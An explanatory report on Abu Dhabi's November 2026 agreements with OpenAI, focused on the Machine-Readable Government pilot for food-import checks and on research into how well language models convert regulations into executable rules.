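# OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with Abu Dhabi on government services and education

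## What did Abu Dhabi and OpenAI sign, and who are the parties?

On 2 November 2026 the Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, met Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. The Crown Prince then watched Abu Dhabi organisations and OpenAI sign four agreements. One launched Machine-Readable Government (MRG), in which AI checks applications against government rules and officials make the decision. Another committed OpenAI and a local technology company to work together for five years to spread OpenAI's models through government, business and education in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The other two concern an oil company and a state investment fund.

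The fullest account is a report by WAM, the UAE's state news agency, which Gulf News published as *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026). Other outlets relied largely on a statement by the Abu Dhabi Media Office, the emirate's press office. Most public information about the agreements is therefore the signatories' own description.

### The parties

Abu Dhabi is the largest of the UAE's seven emirates, and the city of the same name is the national capital. Each emirate has its own ruler and government, which works alongside the federal government. MRG belongs to the emirate of Abu Dhabi. The UAE also has a national programme, which enlisted 17 AI partners in late November and aims to transform half of government operations within two years (Gokulan, *UAE's next AI leap*, 2026). News reports often call both governments "the UAE", so readers can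 easily credit one with the other's plans.

Sheikh Khaled chairs the Abu Dhabi Executive Council, the emirate's cabinet. His father, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, is ruler of Abu Dhabi and president of the UAE. This concentration of power lets the government reorganise quickly. The Next Web's *Abu Dhabi already runs its government on AI* goes further, arguing that the emirate's digital government works only because an absolute monarchy can rebuild the state in a way no democracy could.

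The Department of Government Enablement (DGE) leads and governs MRG. Abu Dhabi created it in 2023 by combining several bodies, including its digital authority, human resources authority and school of government, according to a notice on Zawya, a Middle East business news site. DGE also took over TAMM, the emirate's single app and website for government services, where residents renew identity documents, book doctors and pay parking fines. The Department of Government Enablement (2025) counted more than 1,100 public and private services on TAMM in October 2025. A year later there were more than 1,200, according to CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi & OpenAI Launch Machine-Readable Government Initiative* (2026).

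G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, is already OpenAI's partner in Stargate UAE, a data-centre project described in OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*. Its subsidiary Inception42 sells applied AI and consultancy. In February 2026 the Department of Government Enablement (2026) announced a partnership with "Inception, a G42 company", to put AI into the government's back offices, starting with procurement and matching Emirati job-seekers to posts. Inception42 is probably the same company under a new name, though WAM gives no history of the name. If so, the department had been working with OpenAI's local partner for nearly nine months before the signing.

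### The goal of an AI-native government

Abu Dhabi presents MRG as a step towards becoming the world's first "AI-native government" by 2027, meaning one that has built AI into all of its work rather than adding a few AI tools to existing procedures. The money comes from the Abu Dhabi Government Digital Strategy 2025–2027, which has a budget of AED 13 billion (about $3.5 billion). Fast Company Middle East gives two targets for 2027: a "100% end-to-end digital transformation" and more than 200 AI uses in place across the government. According to the magazine, meeting them involves connecting government data, moving services to sovereign cloud infrastructure, redesigning old processes, and deciding how much responsibility to give AI.

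In February, DGE reported that more than 100 AI uses were already running, about half of the 200 or more planned. The Abu Dhabi Media Office also counts over 100, across more than 40 government entities. Its examples include forecasting demand so that departments can place staff, offering services in more than 15 languages, and prompting residents about a service after a life event such as a birth or a move. These counts do not measure how much of the government's work uses AI, or how well the AI works. They also predate the MRG launch, so the figure of 40 entities that some coverage mentions alongside MRG is not a count of MRG users.

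Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026) is blunter about the goal: "What exists today is a single pilot." That is correct for MRG, which DGE itself calls a pilot, but too harsh for the wider strategy if one accepts the government's own count. Wesam Lootah, DGE's director general for digital government, told Fast Company Middle East that the department's projects are "fully integrated, system-level transformations", not side pilots. Rashid's *Abu Dhabi Invests $3.5 Billion in AI-Powered Government to Automate Public Services* (2026), published three weeks before the OpenAI signing, named winning trust and protecting privacy as the strategy's main difficulties.

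### The four agreements

The table follows WAM's text. "Frontier" models are the most capable ones a company has.

| Agreement | Parties | Subject | Stated term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-Readable Government | Abu Dhabi Government, OpenAI | AI help for officials who check applications against selected rules | None |
| Adoption of frontier AI | Inception42, OpenAI | Spreading OpenAI's models in government, enterprise and education | Five years |
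| Energy | ADNOC, G42 (through Inception42), OpenAI | OpenAI's models in ADNOC's operations | None |
| Investment | Mubadala, Inception42, OpenAI | AI for investment analysis and risk assessment | None |

MRG is the only one of the four with something in use on the day of the signing. Its first pilot was "already in production" with the Abu Dhabi Agriculture and Food Safety Authority (ADAFSA), where it deals with food imports. WAM counts four signed agreements, but it describes only the other three as signed and writes that the government and OpenAI "launched" MRG. It describes the MRG system but doesn't name anyone who signed for the government or set out what the government and OpenAI owe each other.

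ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's national oil company, becomes the first energy company to deploy OpenAI's frontier technology, according to the announcement. Mubadala, the emirate's sovereign investor, will use AI to analyse investments, find opportunities and assess risks.

Inception42 is a party to three of the four agreements, and CairoScene reports that it also worked on the fourth, the ADAFSA pilot. OpenAI supplies the models, and in most cases the G42 group is the intermediary between OpenAI and the Abu Dhabi customer.

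The five-year agreement broadens that role. WAM reports that the two companies will work together to bring AI into public bodies, businesses and education throughout the UAE, not only in Abu Dhabi. The only activity it describes in detail is building and selling products for large organisations, with OpenAI providing its frontier models and engineers, and Inception42 its applied AI and consultants. WAM gives no start date. If the five years run from the signing, they end in November 2031, well after the 2027 deadline for an AI-native government. WAM also does not report whether the arrangement is exclusive, so it is unclear whether an Abu Dhabi department could buy OpenAI's models through another firm, or whether Inception42 could offer a competitor's models.

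None of the four agreements is about education alone, and no school, university or education authority is among the parties. WAM introduces the agreements as "spanning the government, energy and investment sectors" and mentions education only when describing the five-year agreement, each time last, after government and enterprise. Press reports gave education more prominence. The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026) put it alongside government services in the headline, and the Free Press Journal listed it as one of four subjects that the agreements cover. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, wrote that the five-year deal would bring OpenAI's models to "schools", but WAM says only "education", which could equally mean universities or adult training. For education, the signing added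 a general commitment by two companies to encourage the use of AI, and any details about classrooms have to come from other announcements.

### When the partnership began

The work began before the signing. Essaid (2026), in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*, cites a senior Abu Dhabi official as saying that the partnership began early in 2026. That would explain how a pilot could be in production by the day of the ceremony.

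It also fits a report from that time. On 6 February, Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that OpenAI and G42 were building a ChatGPT for the UAE, adapted to the local language, political outlook and speech restrictions. OpenAI officials told Semafor that the UAE government would use it. DGE's deal with Inception followed four days later. WAM does not name the model behind MRG, so there is no basis for assuming that it runs on the adapted ChatGPT.

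OpenAI was already a familiar supplier to Abu Dhabi's government by November 2026. Sheikh Khaled and the chairman of DGE, Ahmed Tamim Al Kuttab, were among the officials present when the UAE president received OpenAI's chief executive in September 2025, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *UAE President receives OpenAI CEO* (2025). In October 2026, a few weeks before the signing, CairoScene reported a plan to train 23,000 Abu Dhabi government employees in AI by 2027, with courses that OpenAI, Microsoft and a local AI university helped to develop.

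### What the parties have not disclosed

WAM's report includes no prices, performance targets or penalties for missing targets for any of the four agreements, and it does not reproduce the contracts. CairoScene and the Free Press Journal, writing that day and the next, added none of these details. The only contractual figure in WAM's report is the five-year term of the Inception42 agreement.

The AED 13 billion that news reports often cite alongside MRG is the three-year budget for the government's entire digital strategy, of which MRG is one part. The announcement does not specify how much of that goes to OpenAI or Inception42, or whether they charge per application, per employee, by the amount of computing, or at a flat rate. The method matters because the government hopes to extend the system, and a charge per application would grow with every service it adds.

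The lack of targets is probably the more serious omission, because outsiders have no published number for judging whether the five-year agreement is late, disappointing or a success. A contract to "enable the adoption" of AI could technically succeed with a handful of customers or with hundreds. Companies often keep their contracts private, and the parties may well have agreed on detailed targets among themselves. But one of the four agreements is with a government and covers how it will apply its own rules to the public, so the case for publishing its terms is stronger.

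### What each side says it gains

Abu Dhabi says the agreements together should raise productivity, make its economy more competitive and help it move towards knowledge-based industries. According to WAM, the meeting was about using AI to "accelerate government transformation" and to strengthen the emirate's position as a global hub for developing and deploying AI. *Why Abu Dhabi's AI deals have global implications* (2026), an editorial in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, also argues that advanced technology and reliable government can reinforce one another.

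Altman's statement is less specific. He credited Abu Dhabi and the UAE with "setting a bold, global standard" for using AI in the public and private sectors, and said OpenAI was proud to support an ambition built on safety, accessibility and responsible innovation. The statement mentions no commercial benefit to OpenAI. He said slightly more about the ADNOC deal. According to the Free Press Journal, which drew on Reuters, he said the models would work on the oil company's hardest and most valuable problems, and named energy as one of the constraints on OpenAI.

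OpenAI still benefits commercially. It gains a government, an oil company and a sovereign fund as customers, and a partner with five years to find more. The company has also been growing through sales to organisations. Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* that these sales had more than doubled in a year.

### The money around the visit

While it negotiated these contracts, OpenAI was also raising money from Abu Dhabi. The main investor there is MGX, an AI investment company set up about two years earlier with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and the UAE's national security adviser. MGX held shares in OpenAI and its competitors Anthropic and xAI before the autumn, according to a Bloomberg report that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised in *OpenAI正洽谈300亿美元融资事宜，估值1.4万亿美元*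 (2026). The summary does not give the size of those holdings.

The terms of the new funding round changed several times in five weeks. On 5 October, *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI was seeking $30 billion from UAE funds and the American asset manager BlackRock, at a valuation OpenAI had set itself. Bloomberg put that valuation at $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March, and reported that MGX and other UAE funds might together contribute up to $10 billion. By 25 October, the valuation had fallen to $1.25 trillion, with UAE investors and the American fund Coatue leading the round (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*). The day after the signing, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) still described the regional funds as in discussions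 over a round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

On Friday 6 November, four days after the ceremony, OpenAI closed the first part of the round. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*, put it at $11 billion, and two investors told Reuters that MGX and SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, took part. They recalled an opening price of $1.5 trillion, higher than the one Bloomberg gave. Deutscher reports that up to $9 billion more could follow, for a total of $20 billion, two thirds of the original maximum. Neither report gives MGX's share of the $11 billion, and the earlier figure of $10 billion was only the most that UAE funds might pay.

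At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the $11 billion from MGX and the other investors amounts to a little under 1 percent of OpenAI, so MGX bought a small stake, whatever its part of the total was.

Mubadala and G42 founded a company that owns part of OpenAI, and in November Mubadala and a G42 subsidiary signed contracts with OpenAI. Because of that stake, institutions close to Abu Dhabi's government now stand to gain if OpenAI's business does well, including its business with that government. The reporting on the funding round and the signings does not describe either as a condition of the other, and their close dates are not evidence that one was.

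## How does the system check an application against the rules?

To bring food into Abu Dhabi, an importer submits certificates and product details. Under MRG, software reads them and checks whether the shipment satisfies each regulation before an official decides.

### The five steps

The official explanation, in the WAM text in Gulf News, covers the process in two sentences. CairoScene adds a few details, and the table combines the two accounts. Neither outlet describes how an application enters the system, but any checking system needs that step.

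| Step | What the two outlets report | What remains undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Convert the rules | The initiative turns a "defined set" of policies and regulations into machine-readable rules | Which rules, in what format, and who checks the conversion |
| 2. Take in the application | Nothing | How the system reads forms, certificates and photographs |
| 3. Compare | AI assesses routine cases against the rules | Which OpenAI model, with what instructions, and how it performed in tests |
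| 4. Return an assessment | Each assessment links to the clause behind it | What the official sees on the screen |
| 5. Decide | Officials keep oversight and answer for the final decision | How closely they review each assessment |

The system covers only a "defined set" of converted regulations, presumably chosen because they suit a computer. An application that raises a question outside the set still needs an official who knows the law. CairoScene adds that human judgement remains for complex cases.

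In the fourth step, AI systems help officials with assessments, according to Gulf News. CairoScene writes that the systems "return decisions", but it also says officials are responsible for final decisions. The two accounts therefore agree in substance, and "assessment" is the more accurate word for what the step produces.

A regulation is "machine-readable" in a loose sense if it is saved as searchable text, and in a stricter sense if it has been turned into a set of conditions that a computer can test as true or false. CairoScene reports that the system converts written policy into "automated compliance checks", which fits the stricter sense.

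### A consignment of cheese

The consignment in this example is fictional, and so are the rules, because the announcement does not list the import requirements that the pilot applies. Suppose that a company imports 500 boxes of French cheese, which reach Abu Dhabi on 20 November 2026. It submits a health certificate, a photograph of the label and a packing list. Four rules apply:

- The exporting country's authorities must have issued a health certificate for the batch.
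- The label must list the ingredients in Arabic.
- At least half of the product's shelf life must remain on arrival.
- The packaging must give adequate protection during transport.

The first step took place months earlier, when food specialists and developers converted the rules. The one on shelf life became this condition:

(expiry date − arrival date) ÷ (expiry date − production date) ≥ 0.5

Even for such a simple rule, they had to choose what "arrival" meant, because a computer needs a specific date where a written regulation can leave the point open. The word could mean the day the ship docks or the day an inspector opens the container, perhaps a week later, and that week could settle the case for a product with a short shelf life.

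When the application comes in, the software has to find three dates. The arrival date is on file and the certificate gives the expiry date as 30 January 2027, but the label shows the production date as 03/10/2026. In France that means 3 October. The total shelf life is then 119 days, and the cheese passes because 71 days, or 60 percent, remain. If the software reads the date as 10 March, the American way, the total becomes 326 days, and the cheese fails because only 22 percent remains. The rule and the arithmetic are the same in both cases, so even a perfect conversion of the regulations would not prevent this mistake.

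If the software gets the date right, it reports that the consignment meets the first three rules and cites the clause for each. A good assessment would also show the facts it used. An official who sees "produced 10 March" beside a photograph of the label can spot the problem in seconds, but a clause number alone would not help them do so.

The packaging rule is harder to convert because a computer can't measure "adequate". The food authority could replace the word with something testable, such as a recorded temperature that never rose above 5°C. But that would change the rule, because a box can stay cold and still arrive crushed. Choosing the substitute is therefore a policy decision for whoever has the power to make food regulations, not for a programmer. The authority could instead ask a language model whether the packaging looks adequate in photographs, but importers would then have no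 standard they could know in advance. The most cautious option, which the software takes in this example, is to leave the rule unconverted and flag it for an official, who examines the packaging, asks for more evidence if necessary, and releases or refuses the cheese.

### Translating once or reading afresh

Developers could build the comparison step in two ways. In the first, a language model or a person translates each regulation into code once, experts check the translation, and ordinary software applies the code to every application. In the second, a language model receives the text of the regulation with each application and works out afresh whether the application satisfies the regulation.

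Public accounts of MRG hint at both approaches. Converting policy into automated checks suggests that the rules are translated in advance. But Gulf News mentions "real-time model computation", so a model apparently also runs while the system is handling cases. Both descriptions would fit a mixed design, in which code applies the rules and the model reads the certificates and labels, which vary too much for ordinary software. This is a guess, but there are good reasons to prefer a mixed design.

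One advantage of translating the regulations into code is consistency, because code gives the same answer whenever it receives the same facts and a language model may not. In *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, Graus (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 convert the same Dutch regulations five times, changing only the worked example in the instructions. Some attempts produced correct rules, while others at the same regulation did not. If the translation happens once, experts can throw out the bad attempts before anybody applies. If the model rereads the regulation for each case, two importers with identical cheese could get different assessments. A mistake in the code is worse in that it affects every applicant until somebody notices, but it is easier to find because it is repeatable.

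Code also links a result to its clause more reliably. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) describes a method in which a language model writes legal provisions as Python code that keeps their section numbers, nesting and cross-references. When a condition fails, the software can look up the section it came from. A model that reads the regulation afresh each time can also cite a clause, but it generates the citation in the same way as the rest of its answer. The clause may exist without being the basis for the result, so an official has to check the regulation.

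Rules seem easier to keep up to date when the model rereads them than when they are written as code, but the model may not use the updated documents properly. When a regulation changes, staff replace the document and the model works from the new text, whereas code requires someone to find every affected condition, rewrite it and test it again. For Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, researchers at Georgetown University gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, official manuals on American welfare benefits and asked it questions about them. Its common errors included giving too much weight to recent policies and overlooking older ones that still applied.

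Long manuals also caused trouble. California's food assistance manual has 1,395 pages, far more than the model could take in at once, so the researchers' software searched the manuals for relevant passages and gave those to the model. When the researchers asked who was eligible for food assistance in Georgia, the model's answer included an age range of 53 to 59 and voluntary enrolment in a work programme. It had apparently received the conditions for that programme and presented them as the conditions for food assistance in general. A small, fixed set of import rules would be easier to search, which may be one reason MRG started there.

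### Forty years of rules as code

People were turning regulations into software long before language models existed. In 1986, Sergot and colleagues published a version of the British Nationality Act written in Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. Graus cites it as an early demonstration that a computer could apply legislation. In France, the open-source project OpenFisca has expressed tax and benefit rules as code since 2011, so that people can calculate what they owe or are entitled to. In the New Zealand government's 2018 Better Rules project, policy staff, legal drafters and programmers worked out the rules together, rather than leaving programmers to guess what a finished law meant.

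The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, brought this work to a wider audience with its 2020 report *Cracking the Code*. As quoted by the Digital Government Hub, the report defines rules as code as "an official version of rules" that computer systems can apply consistently. A department that issues an official version has to take responsibility for it, whereas one that only uses code to check applications can say that the written regulation prevails. The accounts of MRG do not specify what legal status, if any, its converted rules have.

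*Benefit Eligibility Rules* (Kennan and Soka, 2022) calls for eligibility rules as code in US welfare programmes, among other actions.

The closest precedent for MRG is Dutch. The Netherlands runs a portal where people check whether they need a permit for activities that affect the environment, submit notifications and apply. Behind it are tables of conditions that experts wrote from the Environment and Planning Act. Graus gives the example of a wind turbine. The owner has to notify the authorities before building if the answers to four questions come out as follows:

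- Does the turbine generate electricity? Yes.
- Is its rotor more than 2 metres across? Yes.
- Is it part of a wind farm of three or more turbines? No.
- Is it in the North Sea? No.

For any other combination, only general rules apply. Other tables in the portal, which residents and businesses use daily, check whether an applicant has met the requirements for submitting a permit application or a notification. MRG does something similar with import documents. The Dutch government publishes the tables alongside the legal text so that a lawyer can compare the two. WAM and CairoScene mention no such plan for Abu Dhabi.

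WAM calls MRG "the world's first AI-native Machine-Readable Government initiative". The claim would be false without the word "AI-native", because the Dutch portal was already applying machine-readable regulations to permits. The announcement does not explain what makes an initiative AI-native, so the claim is difficult to test. MRG could well be the first centrally led government programme to use large language models for routine checks against converted rules, but WAM does not compare it with programmes in other countries.

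Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement planned automated compliance checks a year before it launched MRG with OpenAI. It wrote that the version of TAMM due in October 2025 would include "predictive decision processing for routine approvals and compliance checks" (Department of Government Enablement, 2025). The two systems may work quite differently, because "predictive" suggests software that learns from past cases rather than testing conditions.

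### How well language models translate rules

Language models could reduce the work of converting regulations into tables. Experts wrote the 95 Dutch tables that Graus studied by hand. Each is a small network of linked tables containing 66 rules on average, for a total of more than 6,000. If a model could do most of that work, a government could convert far more of its regulations.

The Georgetown researchers tested this on SNAP, the American food assistance programme, and Medicaid, which pays for health care for people on low incomes. They published their results on 24 March 2025, according to the Beeck Center's *The Digital Benefits Network and Massive Data Institute Experiment with AI* (2025). In one experiment they gave GPT-4o a template of SNAP rules for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas, with blanks for details such as the income limit for each family size. Relying on its training alone,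 the model got every income and asset limit wrong in all three states. It got the work requirements right in all three and the citizenship requirements right in Georgia and Pennsylvania, probably because those rules differ little from state to state.

The researchers then repeated the task with passages from the states' own policy documents. The model filled in everything correctly except Georgia's certification period (how long an approval lasts), Pennsylvania's deductions and Texas's monthly allotment. The document collection lacked the passage on Georgia's certification period, but the model supplied a value anyway. A system that checks food imports could make the same mistake if its library lacked a circular that amended a regulation.

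Filling in blanks is much easier than working out the logic that connects them. For another experiment, the researchers asked GPT-4o to write a program that determines whether a SNAP applicant in Georgia must register for work. They supplied a policy excerpt that contained all the necessary information and tried three kinds of instruction:

| Instructions | Result |
|---|---|
| A short request | The program ran unstably and gave incorrect answers |
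| Detailed guidance in eight steps | The program ran better and was partly correct |
| Three stages: a summary, then an outline, then code | The program did not run |

The staged method performed worst because each stage lost some of the policy. For example, Georgia exempts people who care for a child under six or for someone who is incapacitated, but the model's outline exempted every carer, and the final code had the same error. This was a small trial of one rule in one state, and the researchers judged the programs by examining them, without test cases from policy experts.

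Graus could test against a better standard, the Dutch tables, which carry legal authority and already work in practice. GPT-5.1 made 1,900 attempts to reproduce them, five for each of the 95 tables under each of four kinds of instruction. For 58 of the tables, Graus could run the model's version and the official one on the same inputs and compare the outcomes, using 13,080 combinations of answers. On average, the two versions agreed in 51 to 53 percent of combinations. Agreement was about 60 percent for tables that check whether an application is complete, the task most like MRG's, and 40 to 43 percent for tables that determine whether someone needs a permit.

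The attempts behind those averages differed widely. If we count only the best of the five attempts at each table, a third of the model's versions matched the official one completely, and half agreed with it in at least 90 percent of combinations. The test was severe in some ways, because it gave rare combinations as much weight as common ones and Graus turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning, which might have helped. But in all these attempts, GPT-5.1 had received the experts' own list of questions and possible outcomes, so it did not have to work out which facts mattered.

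That list brought the structure of the generated tables 37 to 54 percent closer to that of the official ones, according to Graus's measure of similarity, while labels showing who does what in each legal sentence added little. The Georgetown team likewise found that GPT-4o was unreliable without a template. In both projects, people who knew the regulations had to decide what to ask before the model was much use. If the same is true in Abu Dhabi, converting each new set of regulations will take a lot of specialists' time, however capable the model is.

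People also have to test the converted rules on cases with known answers, because reading them through isn't enough to show whether they are right. For a Dutch rule on wind turbine noise, GPT-5.1 produced a table that closely resembled the official one, with a structural similarity of 0.85 out of 1, but gave the same outcome in only 30 percent of combinations. For a rule on alarm systems, its table looked different from the official one, with two decision steps instead of nine, but gave the right outcome every time.

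A much smaller test supports the same conclusion. For *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a researcher had a January 2024 version of ChatGPT-4 translate four legal statements into formal logic in one long session. The researcher corrected the model's errors during the session but found three more only when writing the paper. A department that converts hundreds of statements should not rely on proofreading, since an expert looking for mistakes in only four can miss three errors.

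Some of this checking could be automatic. *Code-as-Auditor* (2026) presents a system in which a language model turns regulations into code, then repeatedly checks its own work for logical gaps and programming errors. The paper reports that such structured code helps with complex compliance questions, but describes translating legal text into formal rules as still prone to error. A model that has misinterpreted a regulation may well repeat the mistake when it checks its work.

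OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, and whatever model ADAFSA uses may do considerably better. ADAFSA could check by running the converted rules on a few thousand past consignments and counting how often the results differ from its officials' decisions, since it presumably has records of both. It may have done this before the pilot went into production, but the launch announcement gives no test results.

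### Finding conflicts and trying out changes

CairoScene reports that putting regulations into a common format can also help officials find overlaps or conflicts between departments and test proposed changes before introducing them. Both uses are possible without having AI check applications.

Rules can easily conflict when departments write them separately. For example, the food authority might want the original health certificate to stay with the goods until they reach the warehouse, while another department wants the importer to hand it in at the port. Both rules are reasonable, but nobody can obey both, and the officials who wrote them may never have read each other's regulations. Once both rules are written as conditions, software can search for situations in which one requires what the other forbids. Ten yes-or-no questions have only 1,024 combinations of answers, so a computer can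 try them all, as Graus did when comparing tables. Larger sets of rules need more selective methods.

The search works only if the departments also use the same terms. If one department's rules refer to an "original certificate" and another's to an "export document", the software will not detect a conflict unless someone has recorded that both terms mean the same document. A common file format does not settle these terms, and agreeing on them across a government is slow. For now, the only reported pilot involves one authority and one subject, so the software can find few, if any, conflicts between departments until others have converted their rules.

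Trying out a rule change is simpler. If the food authority were considering raising the minimum remaining shelf life from a half to two thirds, it could rerun last year's applications under the new condition and count how many more it would have refused. The French cheese, with 60 percent remaining, would be among them. The Georgetown researchers suggest a similar test for welfare benefits, using artificial or anonymised records to estimate how a new rule would affect particular groups.

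Such a rerun would probably overstate the number of refusals, because it assumes that everyone would have behaved the same way under the new rule, when some importers would ship by air or buy fresher stock. The method also works much better with rules in code. If a language model reread the regulation for every application, some results could change between runs even with the old threshold, and officials would have to separate those changes from the effect of the new threshold.

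## Which government services are covered, now and later?

So far, MRG covers only food imports. Abu Dhabi plans to extend it to five other areas, none of which has a published start date.

### In use: food imports

The official announcement in Gulf News calls the food import project a "pilot" that is "already in production". A project can be both. Software is in production when people use it for real work instead of tests. A pilot is a limited first use that an organisation can change or stop before extending it. The food import project is both if ADAFSA's officials use MRG on real consignments, but only for certain foods or a few regulations.

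Neither Gulf News nor CairoScene reports which foods or ports the pilot covers, how many consignments it has assessed, or whether officials do the full manual check as well. In a cautious pilot, they would do both and compare the results, and importers might not notice any difference.

ADAFSA and Abu Dhabi Customs had already set up a "Golden List" of food products with a strong record of compliance, which go through simplified procedures so that inspectors can concentrate on high-risk products, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office. Customs also has an AI system that picks out shipments for extra scrutiny. Both estimate risk from what is known about a product or shipment, while MRG checks whether an application satisfies the regulations. These checks can give different results. For example, a trusted brand of cheese may arrive with an expired certificate. Physical inspections are still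 needed with MRG because a shipment whose papers are in order may be contaminated.

The food authority also had some experience of managing AI. FoodNavigator-Asia's *UAE food sector embracing AI, cloud tech to drive efficiency* (2025) reported that in August 2025 the authority was certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. The certificate covered uses such as data analysis and machine learning in agriculture. It predates the MRG launch by more than a year and is not evidence that the import checks are accurate.

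### Planned: permits, licences and internal rules

CairoScene lists the five planned areas. Abu Dhabi has not published the rules that MRG would apply in any of them, so the checks in this table are illustrative.

| Planned area | What software could check | What would still need judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Construction permits | Building height, distance from the plot boundary, number of parking spaces | Whether an unusual structure is safe |
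| Business and freelance licensing | Whether the documents are valid and the activity is on a permitted list | Where a new kind of work belongs on the list |
| Data access governance | Whether the person asking has the right role and approvals | Whether the purpose justifies the access |
| Compliance with staff rules | Leave balances, pay bands, required qualifications | Misconduct, poor performance, special circumstances |
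| Procurement | Number of bids, deadlines, spending limits | Which bid is the best value |

Checks on construction plans are hard to automate, even though many of the rules are numerical, because the software has to read the drawings. Suppose a house must stand at least three metres from the boundary. Its wall is 3.2 metres away, but a first-floor balcony reaches to within 2.6 metres. Someone has to decide in advance whether balconies count, and the software then has to recognise the balcony on the plan. An engineer still has to judge whether the building will stand up.

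Most of the work in issuing a licence is checking documents, and an ordinary application from an accountant or a translator would need little judgement. Applications that don't clearly fit a category are harder. A photographer who starts selling AI-generated portraits could be classed under photography, software services or retail, and the category might determine whether a licence is available.

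"Data access governance" probably means deciding who in government may see which data, though CairoScene does not explain the term. It seems the least suitable of the five for a rule check. If a transport department asks for hospital records to study road accidents, software can confirm that the right manager signed the request. But whether the study needs patients' names, or only the dates and places of the accidents, depends on what the researchers are trying to find out.

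Many checks in staff rules and procurement are simple arithmetic, such as whether an employee has enough leave left or a purchase exceeds a manager's limit. But software can apply a spending limit correctly to each purchase and still let a manager get around it. A manager with a limit of AED 100,000 might place two AED 90,000 orders in the same week, and each would pass. The software could flag the pair, but an official would have to find out whether the manager had split one purchase to avoid the limit or had two separate needs.

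Three of the five areas are internal to the government, so a resident might never notice MRG there. Applicants would see it in construction permits and licences, which would also benefit most from the planned integration with TAMM, described by CairoScene as still to come. The simplest version would let an applicant submit documents through TAMM and have MRG check them before they reach an official. A more useful version would check them before submission, so the applicant could fix a missing certificate immediately. Abu Dhabi has not disclosed which version it is building.

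### Is there a timetable?

The only deadline that applies is the general one of creating an AI-native government by 2027. Abu Dhabi does not appear to have added any services to MRG since the launch on 2 November.

More news may come from GITEX, a technology fair in Dubai from 7 to 11 December. Rasheed (2026), in *Abu Dhabi to showcase more than 80 AI projects at GITEX 2026*, reported on 24 November that DGE will launch an AI procurement platform there. Abu Dhabi's economic development department is also presenting an AI service on TAMM that guides entrepreneurs from first idea to opening a business. Both overlap with MRG's planned areas, but neither shows that MRG has expanded. The guidance service helps applicants rather than assessing them, and the procurement platform is meant to speed up purchasing and spare staff routine preparation.

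That platform may instead come from the Department of Government Enablement's earlier partnership with Inception. In February the department said the partnership would automate supplier registration, help staff write requests for proposals and provide "virtual purchasing assistants" for repeat orders. A purchasing assistant places an order, whereas an MRG check would establish whether the rules allow it. The government could connect the two but has not announced plans to do so.

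### Excluded: autonomous decisions in serious cases

CairoScene reports that MRG is "not intended to make autonomous decisions" in high-stakes areas, or in cases that materially affect a person's rights, eligibility or access to essential services. The official text in Gulf News states that officials keep oversight and are accountable for final decisions, but it doesn't list such areas or cases.

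The exclusion bars the AI from deciding serious cases alone, but the AI may still examine them. MRG could check an application for housing assistance, for instance, as long as an official decided it. If officials do decide every case, the exclusion changes nothing. It would matter only if Abu Dhabi later let the software decide simple cases alone. Excluding serious cases by name suggests that the government wants to keep that option open for other cases, though the exclusion may only be meant to reassure people.

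Freelance licensing shows how hard it would be to draw the line. Suppose a graphic designer applies for a licence and the software finds that the proposed activity is not on the permitted list. A refusal would stop the designer from doing that work legally, and the lost income could be serious. Whether someone qualifies for a licence is also a question of eligibility in the ordinary sense. On that reading, the exclusion covers every licence application, including the routine ones that MRG is meant to speed up.

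The word "materially" allows a narrower reading. If the designer only forgot to attach a copy of a passport, a rejection can be fixed with a few minutes' work and a second attempt, and few people would call that a material effect on their rights. The same service can therefore produce some cases that materially affect rights and others that don't, so Abu Dhabi cannot separate them by listing services. It would have to sort individual cases, and the software might be unable to classify a case until it had finished the check.

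One workable rule would let software approve applications but leave every refusal to an official. This would protect applicants well but do less for other people, who can also be harmed by a wrong approval. Neighbours could have to live beside a building that should not have received a permit, and a patient's records could go to the wrong department because of someone else's application.

Food imports raise the same problem. The applicant is usually a company, so a decision on a consignment seldom affects an individual's rights or eligibility. But releasing contaminated food could make many people ill, which is surely high-stakes. Whether the exclusion applies to MRG's only working service depends on what "high-stakes" means, and CairoScene does not define it. DGE, which governs the initiative, would presumably have to do so.

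The UAE has a separate, more ambitious federal programme, under which it plans to use agentic AI (AI that carries out tasks itself) for "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026). It launched the programme's first AI assistants, for areas including procurement and taxation, in May 2026, according to Emirates247's *UAE launches AI assistants for government services, says Mohammed bin Rashid* (2026).

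### The wider programme and its 100 AI uses

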